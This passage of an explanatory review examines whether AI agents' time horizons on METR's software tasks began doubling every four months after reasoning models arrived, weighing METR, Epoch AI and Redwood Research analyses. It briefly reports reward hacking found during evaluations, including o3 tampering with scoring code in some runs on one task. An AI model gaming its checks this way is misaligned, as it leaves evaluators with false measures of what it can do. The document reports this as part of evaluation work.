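# Did reasoning models speed up the growth of AI agents' time horizons? The evidence for a four-month doubling

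## Time horizons, doubling times and reasoning models

An AI agent's time horizon measures its ability by how long a skilled human needs for the hardest tasks the agent can complete with a 50% success rate. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025 and found that the horizons of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Among models released from 2024 on, many of them "reasoning models", the horizon seemed to double about every four months, and researchers disagree over whether that speed-up was real and lasting.

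A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows by a factor of about 3.3 in one year and 11 in two, compared with 8 and 64 if it doubles every four months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the METR paper behind the measure, estimated when an agent would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. Its central estimate from the long-run trend was mid-2029. Using the 2024 and 2025 trend alone, it put half the probability in 2027 or even late 2026.

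They also explained why the doubling time deserves more scrutiny than any single measurement. OpenAI's model o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, so a horizon of one working month was about eight doublings away, or 4.8 years at the 218 days per doubling they assumed. Models would reach that horizon 0.6 years later if the true horizons were only half as long as measured, but 4.8 years later if each doubling took twice as long.

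### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first measures how long tasks take people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents. They earn bonuses for finishing a task and for finishing it quickly. METR then calculates a task's length as the geometric mean of the times from only the successful attempts, which suits times that vary widely. For the first task set, Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human attempts totalling 2,529 hours, and relied on researchers' estimates for 21 tasks.

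These professionals are skilled in their field but unfamiliar with the specific project. When Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors a few real problems from one of METR's code repositories, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A "two-hour task" on METR's scale is therefore closer to two hours of work for a new hire or freelancer than to two hours for someone who already knows the code.

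Next, the agents attempt the same tasks. An agent is a language model plus a scaffold, the program that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results. Each agent tries each task several times (eight in the original paper, six in METR's later practice), and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. If a task has a continuous score, METR sets the pass mark at human-level performance. Staff also check for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score without doing the intended work.

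The last step is a curve. For each agent METR fits a logistic function that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of human time:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the probability that the agent completes a task, t is the time the task takes a human, and h is the agent's time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The fit takes t from the human timings and finds the h and β that best match the agent's successes and failures. Each task in a family of n similar tasks gets a weight of 1/√n, because an agent tends to succeed or fail at similar tasks together. When t equals h, the logarithms cancel and σ(0) = 0.5, so h is the task length at which the agent has a 50% chance of success under the fitted model.

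For an imaginary agent with h = 64 minutes and β = 0.6, using base-2 logarithms, a 16-minute task is two halvings below the horizon, so p = σ(0.6 × 2) = σ(1.2), or about 77%. A 256-minute task is two doublings above the horizon, so p falls to about 23%. The agent's 80% time horizon, the task length at which p = 80%, is about 13 minutes. This is about a fifth of its 50% horizon, which is typical of real models. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

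The curve describes an average over tasks that differ a lot. METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A horizon measures how long tasks take humans, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than humans. The tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons in other kinds of work to differ by orders of magnitude.

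### From horizons to a doubling time

To turn a set of horizons into a growth rate, METR plots the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line:

log₂ h = a + b·d

The date d is in days, a is a constant that sets the height of the line, and b is the line's slope. With logarithms to base 2, b is the number of doublings per day, so the doubling time is 1/b days. With natural logarithms, it is ln 2/b days. For instance, a slope of 0.0051 doublings per day means one doubling every 196 days.

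The trend line includes only frontier models, meaning those whose time horizon exceeded that of every model released before them. Weak or cheap releases therefore do not pull the line down. Of the 33 models with estimates on METR's first task set by January 2026, 17 qualified.

On that task set, METR estimated a doubling time since 2019 of 196 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 162 to 223. METR calls this seven months, though it is closer to six and a half. At that rate, horizons grow about 3.6-fold a year. Kwa and colleagues, whose data ended with OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, estimated 207 days. Their doubling time for 80% horizons was nearly identical, at 204 days, so the trend does not depend on the choice of a 50% success rate. The first and last models in their data provide a rough check. Horizons rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in February 2019 to 110 minutes for o3, a ratio of 3,300.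 That is 11.7 doublings in about 2,250 days, or one every 193 days.

The straight line fits well over the whole period, explaining at least 96% of the variation in log horizon in the original analysis. Growth by a fixed number of minutes per year fitted poorly, as did a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Kwa and colleagues had data on only 12 frontier models, so they thought a curve with more parameters would be more likely to overfit than to predict well.

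The confidence interval comes from 10,000 random resamples of the task families, tasks and attempts, with the line refitted each time. It therefore reflects how much the slope depends on which tasks METR happened to pick. Every resample uses the same list of models, so the interval doesn't reflect how the slope might have differed if a few companies had released slightly different models. That is a serious omission when the claim concerns only a year or two of releases.

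Within those limits, the slope is more reliable than any single horizon. A task set that happens to be easy for AI raises every model's horizon together, which shifts the trend line up without changing its slope. A November 2026 reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), supports this. It carried the uncertainty in the human timings through to the final results, and doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variant. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. If METR's stronger professionals tended to get the harder tasks, the doubling time itself could be wrong, but the public data can't be used to test for this.

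### The three task sets

METR has changed its tasks twice, and doubling times from different sets are not strictly comparable.

The original set of March 2025, TH1, has 170 tasks from three sources. Sixty-six are single steps that take a human between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. METR wrote these to extend the trend backwards, since GPT-3 scored zero on everything longer. Another 97 come from a collection called HCAST and take from a minute to 30 hours. They include fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes), writing a script to convert data from one format to another by inferring the rules from examples (56 minutes), and writing custom graphics-card code that speeds up a trading simulation thirtyfold (8 hours). The remaining seven are research-engineering problems in machine learning from a collection called RE-Bench,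 each rated at eight hours.

TH1.1 followed in January 2026 with 228 tasks. METR added 73, removed 15 and revised 53, often because a description was confusing or the scoring was easy to cheat. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had human timings for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. It re-measured 14 models, all from 2023 or later. Combining the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with the new ones gave the same long-run doubling time as before, but the doubling times for recent years alone became shorter. By May 2026 the best models were becoming too capable for this set too, and METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

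Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues introduced the third set, TH2, in November 2026, when they published METR's new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. TH2 adds more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take humans far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. The article also attributes a four-month doubling time to METR's original plot. METR's headline figure for that plot was seven months, and the four-month figure came only from the most recent models on it.

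### Reasoning models

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers or acts. Users could already ask earlier models to work step by step, and METR's scaffolds did so. Developers then changed the training by rewarding attempts that reached a checkable right answer, which led the models to write much longer and more useful chains of thought, with false starts and corrections.

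Noticing mistakes helps an agent a lot, because a long task offers many chances to get stuck. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed attempts by a GPT-4 model from November 2023 and 32 by o1. The GPT-4 agent repeated an action that was not working in 12 of its failures, compared with 2 for the o1 agent. The o1 agent gave up too early more often (16 times against 8), but it was also failing on harder tasks, which makes the counts hard to compare directly.

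OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. The table lists the six releases that matter most to the dispute. The horizon for o1 comes from Kwa and colleagues, and the others come from METR's January 2026 comparison. Ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Developer | Released | Horizon in TH1 (minutes) | Horizon in TH1.1 (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
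| o1-preview | OpenAI | September 2024 | – | – |
| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | 39 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | OpenAI | April 2025 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | November 2025 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

The ranges are wide, especially for the newest model, because few tasks in either set were long enough to make it fail. The figure for o3 also depends on the analysis. It is 110 minutes in the paper, 94 in METR's later TH1 table and 121 in TH1.1. Kwa and colleagues gave o1-preview and o1 different scaffolds from earlier models because they found that the two struggled to use tools and respond to feedback. The o1 scaffold had the model propose six possible actions at each step, score them and carry out the best.

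The timing also doesn't fully fit the claim that reasoning models caused the speed-up. METR's faster trend includes models released from January 2024 on, eight months before o1-preview, so some of them were not reasoning models.

These points have three possible explanations. Progress may have sped up in 2024 and stayed at the faster rate, in which case horizons will keep doubling about every four months. Progress may instead have followed one steady trend, with the recent models above it only because a few strong releases happened to come close together. Or reasoning training may have sped up growth temporarily, and growth will return to its earlier pace once developers have used up the easy gains.

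## The case for a lasting change of pace from 2024

If AI progress sped up in 2024 and stayed faster, measures of ability other than METR's tasks should also have started rising faster at about that time, and forecasts that allow for the speed-up should be more accurate than those that extend the earlier trend. Researchers have checked both since March 2025. Most of their results favour a real change, although several share data.

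### The first signs

Kwa and colleagues suggested a speed-up in the paper that introduced the time horizon, writing in the abstract that the trend "may have accelerated since 2024". Their clearest evidence was o3, which they added after the first version of the paper. Chance scatter would put a model as far above the long-run line as o3 only about six times in a thousand (p = 0.006). The result held when they used continuous scores instead of marking each attempt as a success or failure. But the test covers only one model, and a one-time jump could equally explain its result. They wrote that they had too few models to tell the faster trend from noise, and they left a formal test for a change of slope to later work.

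Two side results in the paper also pointed to faster recent growth. When METR dropped the 66 single-step tasks and looked only at 2023 to 2025, horizons grew about 20% faster than over the whole period since 2019. METR also repeated the analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real programming issues from open-source projects. Horizons there doubled about every 70 days from late 2023 through 2024, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The 70-day figure is probably too short, because the SWE-bench annotators underestimated how long the easiest tasks take a human. That makes the older, weaker models look worse than they were, and the growth since then look faster.

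OpenAI's release of o3 and o4-mini in April 2025 gave METR its first chance to compare new models with projections it had already made. According to the system card for the two models (OpenAI, 2025), METR measured horizons of about 90 minutes for o3 and 75 minutes for o4-mini, and found both more capable than other public models and than it had projected from earlier trends. METR counted successful reward hacks as failures, so the cheating it caught does not explain the result. It caught o3 trying to reward hack in roughly 1% of all attempts, and on one task the agent successfully tampered with the scoring code in 5 of 24 runs. METR had updated its tasks since March, so it also ran both models on the original tasks to place them on the trend line.

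In METR's later TH1 figures, the horizon rose from 56 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 94 minutes for o3, released 51 days later. A doubling time of 207 days would have taken it to only 66 minutes by then, and a four-month doubling time to 75. However, o3's confidence interval covers all of these horizons. The result for o4-mini adds little evidence, since the same developer released that model on the same day and it probably shared much of o3's training. In its *June August 2025 Progress Report* (2025), METR still wrote only that capabilities "may have recently advanced even faster than the long-term trend".

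### Doubling times by starting year

In January 2026 METR revisited the trend with seven more months of releases and the larger TH1.1 task set. It fitted separate lines to the frontier models released since 2019, since 2023 and since 2024. The table gives the doubling time for each line, with a 95% confidence interval where METR calculated one, and the implied yearly growth.

| Models released | Doubling time in TH1 (days) | Growth per year in TH1 | Doubling time in TH1.1 (days) | Growth per year in TH1.1 |
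|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 3.6-fold | 196.5 | 3.6-fold |
| From 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 4.6-fold | 131 (107–161) | 6.9-fold |
| From 2024 | 109 | 10-fold | 89 | 17-fold |

In both task sets, the doubling time falls as the starting year moves later, as expected if growth has sped up. The first row understates the contrast because the trend line from 2019 also includes the recent period of faster growth. The "four-month" doubling time is a round number for estimates that range from 2.9 months (TH1.1, from 2024) to 5.4 months (TH1, from 2023).

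The evidence for a faster pace is firmer from 2023 onward than from 2024 onward. In TH1.1, the interval for the doubling time from 2023 onward ends at 161 days, just below the TH1 interval for all years, which starts at 162 days. METR gave no intervals for the 2024 figures, and the intervals it did give don't account for uncertainty from the choice of models.

The new tasks shortened the recent doubling times by about a fifth but did not change the all-years figure. This is partly because the three oldest models kept their TH1 estimates, so the early end of the trend line stayed fixed. The estimates for two 2023 versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Lower estimates for GPT-4 make growth look slower before GPT-4 and faster after it, and the two effects nearly cancel over the whole period.

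A rough calculation with just GPT-2, GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 shows this. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes in TH1 and 3.5 minutes in TH1.1. Dividing the days between two models by the number of doublings gives these average doubling times:

| Period | TH1 (days) | TH1.1 (days) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-4 | 203 | 222 |
| GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 172 | 151 |
| GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 189 | 187 |

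The all-years figure could therefore stay the same even if the trend bends more sharply in the middle. METR also found that a straight line fitted the combined TH1.1 data slightly less well than the TH1 data. Some of that bend may come from the new tasks, which METR thinks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The figures may have shifted a little since January, because METR corrected an error in its curve-fitting in March 2026.

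If a lucky run of strong models explained the faster growth since 2024, growth should return to its earlier rate as more models are released. By the end of 2025, it had not fully done so. From o3 to Claude Opus 4.5, horizons doubled about every 137 days in TH1 and every 158 days in TH1.1. These doubling times are longer than METR's figures for the whole period from 2024, but still well below the earlier 196 days. The estimate for Opus 4.5 is too uncertain to support a stronger conclusion.

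### A break at a date the data choose

METR's starting years are round dates, and the suspicion that 2024 was special came from looking at the same models used to measure the trend. Choosing a window this way can make a lucky run look like a trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, reduced this problem by using a statistical fit to find the date of any break. It also used a different collection of benchmarks.

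Most benchmarks last only a year or two before the best models score close to 100%, so no single one can track progress for long. Ho and colleagues combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, using the equation

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the capability of the model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α sets how sharply scores rise with capability. This is the same S-shaped curve that METR uses, except that difficulty comes from the models' scores instead of from human working time. When enough models have taken some of the same benchmarks, the fit can place all of them on one scale, even if two particular models share no benchmark. GPT-4 gets 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 gets 2.65. The equation contains no dates, so it does not assume any pattern of growth.

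Ho and colleagues then fitted a two-piece line to the frontier models, estimating the date of the break and both slopes from the data. The break fell in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before it and by 0.689 afterwards, which is 1.95 times as fast and narrowly below the twofold increase they had set as their threshold for detecting an acceleration. They pointed out that METR's doubling time also shortened in 2024, from seven months to four, which means growth became about 1.75 times as fast.

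The same paper's capability scores can be roughly converted into time horizons. Among models with both a capability score and a METR horizon, capability predicted the logarithm of the horizon fairly well (R² = 0.85), with each extra unit of capability corresponding to a horizon about 40 times as long (e^3.69). The slopes before and after the break therefore convert to doubling times of 6.4 and 3.3 months. These are close to METR's figures, but the conversion uses METR's data, so only the date of the break and the ratio of the slopes are separate evidence.

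The test's tendency to give false alarms matters more than the narrow miss. Ho and colleagues tried the test on artificial data. When they built in a twofold acceleration and a moderate amount of noise, the test found it within two or three months. When they built in no acceleration, the test still detected one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Even if the test never missed a real acceleration, a positive result would therefore raise the odds of one by a factor of only 2.6 (1 divided by 0.38). Ho and colleagues recommend using the test as a prompt for further investigation.

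Part of the steeper slope may also come from a one-time jump in capability. In their list of scores, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, has a capability of 1.81, and OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini, released that September, has 2.16 at its high setting. That gain of 0.35 in three months equals a full year of growth at the earlier rate. Between o1-mini and GPT-5, released eleven months later, capability rose by another 0.49, or about 0.54 units a year. A two-piece line whose pieces must meet at the break would show the jump as a steeper slope. On these few models, growth after the jump was about 1.5 times as fast as before the break, a smaller speed-up than the fitted line suggests.

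Ho and colleagues also extended the capability trend as it stood at the start of September 2024 and found that it slightly underestimated capabilities over the following year. Every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. But they chose the starting date to coincide with the arrival of reasoning models, so one forecast that fell short is weak evidence of a general change. Forecasts from many starting dates would be more convincing.

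### Which curve predicts best

Epoch AI did this in April 2026. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), its researchers fitted eight curves to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted later models. The measures were:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a continuously updated version of the scale that Ho and colleagues built, with data going back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022
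- the logarithm of METR's TH1.1 horizons
- a mathematics index, which Epoch AI built from results on individual questions in several benchmarks, ranging from school competitions to the much harder FrontierMath
- an index from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code and earn points for how accurately it classifies data.

The table lists the curves roughly from slowest to fastest growth. In each, y is the capability measure, t is the time in years since the first observation, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. For METR's data, y is a logarithm, so a straight line means a constant doubling time, and a curve that bends upwards means the doubling time keeps getting shorter.

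| Curve | Formula | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | Progress at one constant rate |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for non-reasoning and reasoning models | A possible jump and a possible new rate |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two that meet at a break | At most one change of rate, at a date the fit chooses |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
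| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | A rate that rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Acceleration that depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | A rate that rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Growth without limit as a finite date approaches |

Curves with more constants can fit noise, so Epoch AI compared the curves by expanding-window cross-validation. For METR's horizons, it first fitted each curve to the models released up to January 2024 and used it to predict the later ones. It then added the next model to the fitting data, refitted the curves and predicted again, repeating this until no models were left. A curve's score was the square root of its average squared prediction error for models released within six months of the last one in the fitting data, a period Epoch AI had chosen in advance.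 The first fits used data up to June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML.

Epoch AI also considered whether companies were simply releasing models more often. An ordinary fit gives more weight to periods with many releases, and faster releases can look like faster progress. Epoch AI therefore prepared the data in four ways. One used every model that set a record, and another used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two turned the records into daily values, either by holding the last record until the next one or by drawing a straight line between them. The main conclusions held for all four.

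Fitting separate trends to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions on the ECI, METR's time horizons and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started above the non-reasoning trend and then improved roughly two to three times as fast. For time horizons, that speedup would shorten a doubling time of seven months to between 2.3 and 3.5 months.

That steeper slope matters because a jump alone could have produced some of METR's results. If horizons kept doubling every seven months, but reasoning training added a single one-time doubling, they would double 4.4 times over two years instead of 3.4. Someone who compared only the first and last models would calculate a doubling time of 5.4 months, even though the underlying rate had never changed. Fitting a separate line to each kind of model can distinguish a jump from a faster rate, and Epoch AI found both.

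The study is the best evidence that a single straight line no longer describes progress on these measures. Its evidence about what has replaced that line is weaker. Several other accelerating curves also predicted well on each measure, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate. It checked which results were fragile by rerunning the comparison without individual models or short stretches of data, and counted a curve among the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of the reruns. It described this technique as approximate, not a formal statistical test.

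Forecasts depend heavily on which of these curves is used. With the reasoning split, horizons keep doubling at a new, constant rate. With a quadratic or an exponential, the doubling time keeps shrinking, and 2024 was not a special year. The reasoning split relies on hindsight, because a forecaster in early 2024 could not have known that reasoning models would become a separate group with its own trend. The division between the groups is also not clean, because within a few months developers began to use more reinforcement learning after the initial training, let models use more computation on each answer, and trained them to write out their reasoning. The study dates the change to that period but does not identify which of these caused it.

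WeirdML was the exception, with no sign of acceleration. A single straight line predicted its results best. Epoch AI suggested that the test conditions could explain this, because a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. The data may also be too thin. They cover only about a year before reasoning models, so a change of slope would be easy to miss, and WeirdML is only weak evidence against a speed-up. Still, it is an automatically scored programming benchmark, the kind of task on which a speed-up seemed most likely, so the faster rate may not extend even to all programming.

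### Other kinds of task

Epoch AI noted that the three measures that show an acceleration concentrate on programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers and developers can easily train models on such tasks. The year before, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) had used existing benchmark scores to estimate horizons for a wider range of tasks, including science questions, mathematics contests, computer use and self-driving.

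They used the same logistic curve as for METR's own tasks, adjusted for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. If a benchmark reported scores by difficulty level, they could estimate both the horizon h and the steepness β. Many reported only one overall percentage, which isn't enough to determine both. For these they assumed β = 0.6, the average on METR's tasks, and searched for the horizon that would reproduce the score. When they tested this method on METR's own data, the estimates were usually within 25% of the original horizons and always within a factor of two.

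They left a benchmark out of the main comparison if longer tasks were hardly any harder for most models, which ruled out video understanding. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos shorter than two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes, so the length of a video is only weakly related to the difficulty of the question.

| Field | Benchmarks | Horizon | Doubling time |
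|---|---|---|---|
| Science, mathematics and software | GPQA Diamond, MATH, Mock AIME, LiveCodeBench, METR's tasks | About 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use | OSWorld, WebArena | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving | Tesla Full Self-Driving | Not comparable | About 20 months |

METR's tasks were in the middle of the first group, with horizons of around 100 minutes that had doubled about every four months since 2024. On Mock AIME, a set of practice problems for an American mathematics competition, horizons doubled about every three months. Agents that operate a computer through its screen or browser were about two years behind the first group but improving at a similar rate. METR found no field in which growth was clearly slowing.

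The comparison makes it unlikely that a four-month doubling time is a quirk of METR's tasks. It is much weaker evidence that the rate changed in 2024, because METR calculated one growth rate per field and did not compare the years before and after. Some of the data also start too late for a before-and-after comparison. For example, the data for LiveCodeBench, a competitive-programming benchmark, begin with Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in March 2024. A field that had always doubled every three or four months would look the same in this analysis as one that had only recently sped up.

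The human times are also rough. For mathematics, METR's Thomas Kwa timed himself on 28 practice problems and got 24 right. For LiveCodeBench, he used about 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard problems, based on how long they had taken him when he was preparing for job interviews. METR warned that the growth rates are fairly sensitive to such estimates. It also noted a possible selection effect, since people may build benchmarks in areas where they expect rapid progress in the following months.

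Self-driving is the only field in the comparison with data from actual use, and its growth is by far the slowest. METR took the average distance that Teslas drove before the driver took back control, as recorded by surveys and tracking apps, and converted it into time. The slow growth is a reason not to assume that every skill improves as fast as programming. However, METR thinks that Tesla's rival Waymo, which does not publish the necessary data, is probably far ahead, so these figures probably do not show the frontier. Tesla's software is also not a general-purpose language model, so its progress is weak evidence of what reasoning training did for models such as o3.

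### How much of the evidence is independent

The doubling times by starting year, the o3 result and one of Epoch AI's four measures all come from METR's tasks. TH1.1 kept 155 of the original tasks, so it was not a fresh sample. Epoch AI found a speed-up in METR's horizons by applying a better statistical test to data that had already suggested one.

The break test by Ho and colleagues, the ECI and the mathematics index do not depend on METR's tasks, but they overlap with one another. The ECI applies Ho and colleagues' method to an updated version of the benchmark collection they used, and FrontierMath is part of both that collection and the mathematics index. METR's comparison across fields also took its GPQA and Mock AIME scores from Epoch AI. When the overlapping results are counted together, two largely separate sets of test results, METR's tasks and Epoch AI's collection, show a speed-up,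 while WeirdML does not.

Even those two are independent only in their tasks, because they mostly measure the same models from the same few companies. If OpenAI had finished o1 and o3 half a year later, the trend since 2024 would have looked flatter on both.

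## The case for one steady trend, and how many models the speed-up rests on

In August 2025, shortly after GPT-5 came out, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research estimated that horizons had doubled about every 135 days so far that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 over the whole record. Growth in 2025 was therefore perhaps 50% faster than usual. But Greenblatt thought the data were consistent with a speed-up "driven by a one-time bump as of the o3 release", with growth since o3 closer to its historical rate. He expected a doubling time of about 170 days over the next two years. At the start of 2025 he had thought that much larger reinforcement learning runs might bring eight-hour horizons by August, but GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours, so he cut his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%.

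METR was also cautious when it announced TH1.1 in January 2026, writing that over the course of 2025 it had measured "a rate of increase consistent with historical trends". Yet a week earlier, one of the original paper's main authors wrote in a note on the method's limits (METR, 2026) that horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months. That is one doubling every three and a half months. At the seven-month rate, horizons would have grown 2.4-fold over the same period.

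Both statements can be true, because a line fitted to seven years of data changes little when growth speeds up in the last year. Kwa and colleagues gave a long-run doubling time of 212 days in the first version of their paper, in March 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249. Constant growth from GPT-2's time horizon to that of Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, would mean a doubling time of 187 days, which is inside that interval. Someone who had predicted steady growth in March 2025 still had no strong reason to give up the prediction by December.

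A single steady trend fits the middle of the record poorly. A line that doubles every 187 days from GPT-2's two seconds reaches about 31 minutes by March 2024. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, the best model METR tested from that month, had a horizon of 4 minutes in TH1.1 and 6 in TH1. The steady trend therefore overestimates the horizons of early 2024 models by a factor of five to eight, while METR's error bars have usually been about a factor of two in each direction.

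At the start of 2026, forecasters were still unsure whether growth had sped up. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, recalled in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the long-run trend implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median forecast to 24 hours because the recent doubling time might have been shorter. A four-month doubling time would have implied nearly 40 hours, which was about her 80th percentile.

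### Whether 2024 or 2025 was the fast year

Greenblatt's estimates used METR's original task set, TH1. The average doubling times between pairs of models in TH1 are close to Greenblatt's figures for 2024 and 2025, but the averages within each year are different in TH1.1.

| From | To | Doubling time in TH1 (days) | Doubling time in TH1.1 (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | o1 (December 2024) | 180 | 116 |
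| o1 (December 2024) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 134 | 98 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 102 | 188 |

Growth speeds up from each stretch to the next in TH1, but in TH1.1 it is already fast in 2024 and slows to nearly the historical rate at the end of 2025. Both versions cover the same models, with the same release dates, and share most of their tasks.

The best reply to Greenblatt's view that 2024 was an ordinary year is that it depended on GPT-4's old score. METR has since cut its estimate for the November 2023 version from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and with the new figure 2024 no longer looks ordinary. But TH1.1 supports his suspicion that growth slowed again after o3 better than TH1 does. His forecast of 170 days per doubling, applied to GPT-5's TH1.1 horizon of 214 minutes, gives 334 minutes for the release date of Claude Opus 4.5. METR measured 320 minutes, but with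 an interval of 170 to 729, so the close match is partly luck.

### Ten models from two companies

When METR first suggested a speed-up in March 2025, Kwa and colleagues had "only six models" from 2024 and early 2025, and they wrote that this made them much less confident in the recent trend.

They had already seen that a trend estimated from a short period can be unstable. In early work they measured nine models from 2023 and 2024 on tasks of a minute or longer, and with one more model added they found that horizons doubled about every six months. When they kept only the 2024 models, the doubling time fell to about three months. They concluded that no extrapolation from this data would be robust, so they wrote single-step tasks that let them measure GPT-2 and GPT-3. Even on the full task set, the estimated doubling time for 2024 models rose from 104 days in the first version of the paper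 to 143 days in a later one.

For TH1.1, METR re-measured 14 of the 33 models it had tested before. It left out the others because their developers had withdrawn them, they needed a very different scaffold, or they had been too far from the frontier to affect the trend. It counted 11 of the 14 as frontier models. The table lists the frontier models released from 2024 on, with METR's horizon for each rounded to the minute and a 95% confidence interval where METR gave one in its January comparison.

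| Model | Developer | Released | Horizon in TH1.1 (minutes) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 4 March 2024 | 4 | – |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 13 May 2024 | 6 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 11 | – |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 19 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | Anthropic | 22 October 2024 | 20 | – |
| o1 | OpenAI | 5 December 2024 | 38 | – |
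| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 February 2025 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 24 November 2025 | 320 | 170–729 |

With the two GPT-4 versions from 2023, that makes 12 frontier models, one more than METR's own count, probably because rounding hides a near-tie. The new Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat o1-preview by about a minute, and the second GPT-4 beat the first by six seconds. METR's January note argues that such margins mean nothing, and that it makes little sense to care whether a model is just below the frontier or 10% or 20% above it. METR's trend lines nevertheless include or exclude models on that basis.

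Five of the ten models come from OpenAI and five from Anthropic. Some are close relatives, such as o1-preview and o1 or the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the ten models provide fewer than ten separate pieces of evidence. METR also warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models, because it doesn't have the staff to test every release.

The 2026 post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* accepts the speed-up. It calls METR's original suggestion of one speculative, because that was based on only six data points, and treats TH1.1 as the confirmation. But only three frontier models in TH1.1 (o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5) came out after METR made the suggestion. The rest of the change came from re-measuring models METR already knew about.

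Those three are still a fair test, since nobody could have chosen them to fit the claim. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes, the horizon would reach 157 minutes by 24 November 2025 if it doubled every 196 days, and about 283 minutes if it doubled every four months. METR's estimate of 320 minutes favours the faster rate, but the lower end of its interval, 170 minutes, is only just above the slower prediction, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon is uncertain too.

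### Moving the starting point

With only a few models, the calculated growth rate can change a lot depending on which model the calculation starts from. Every row of the next table ends at Claude Opus 4.5 and uses TH1.1 horizons. For example, growth from 3.5 to 320 minutes is a factor of 91, or 6.51 doublings. Over 986 days, that is one doubling every 151 days.

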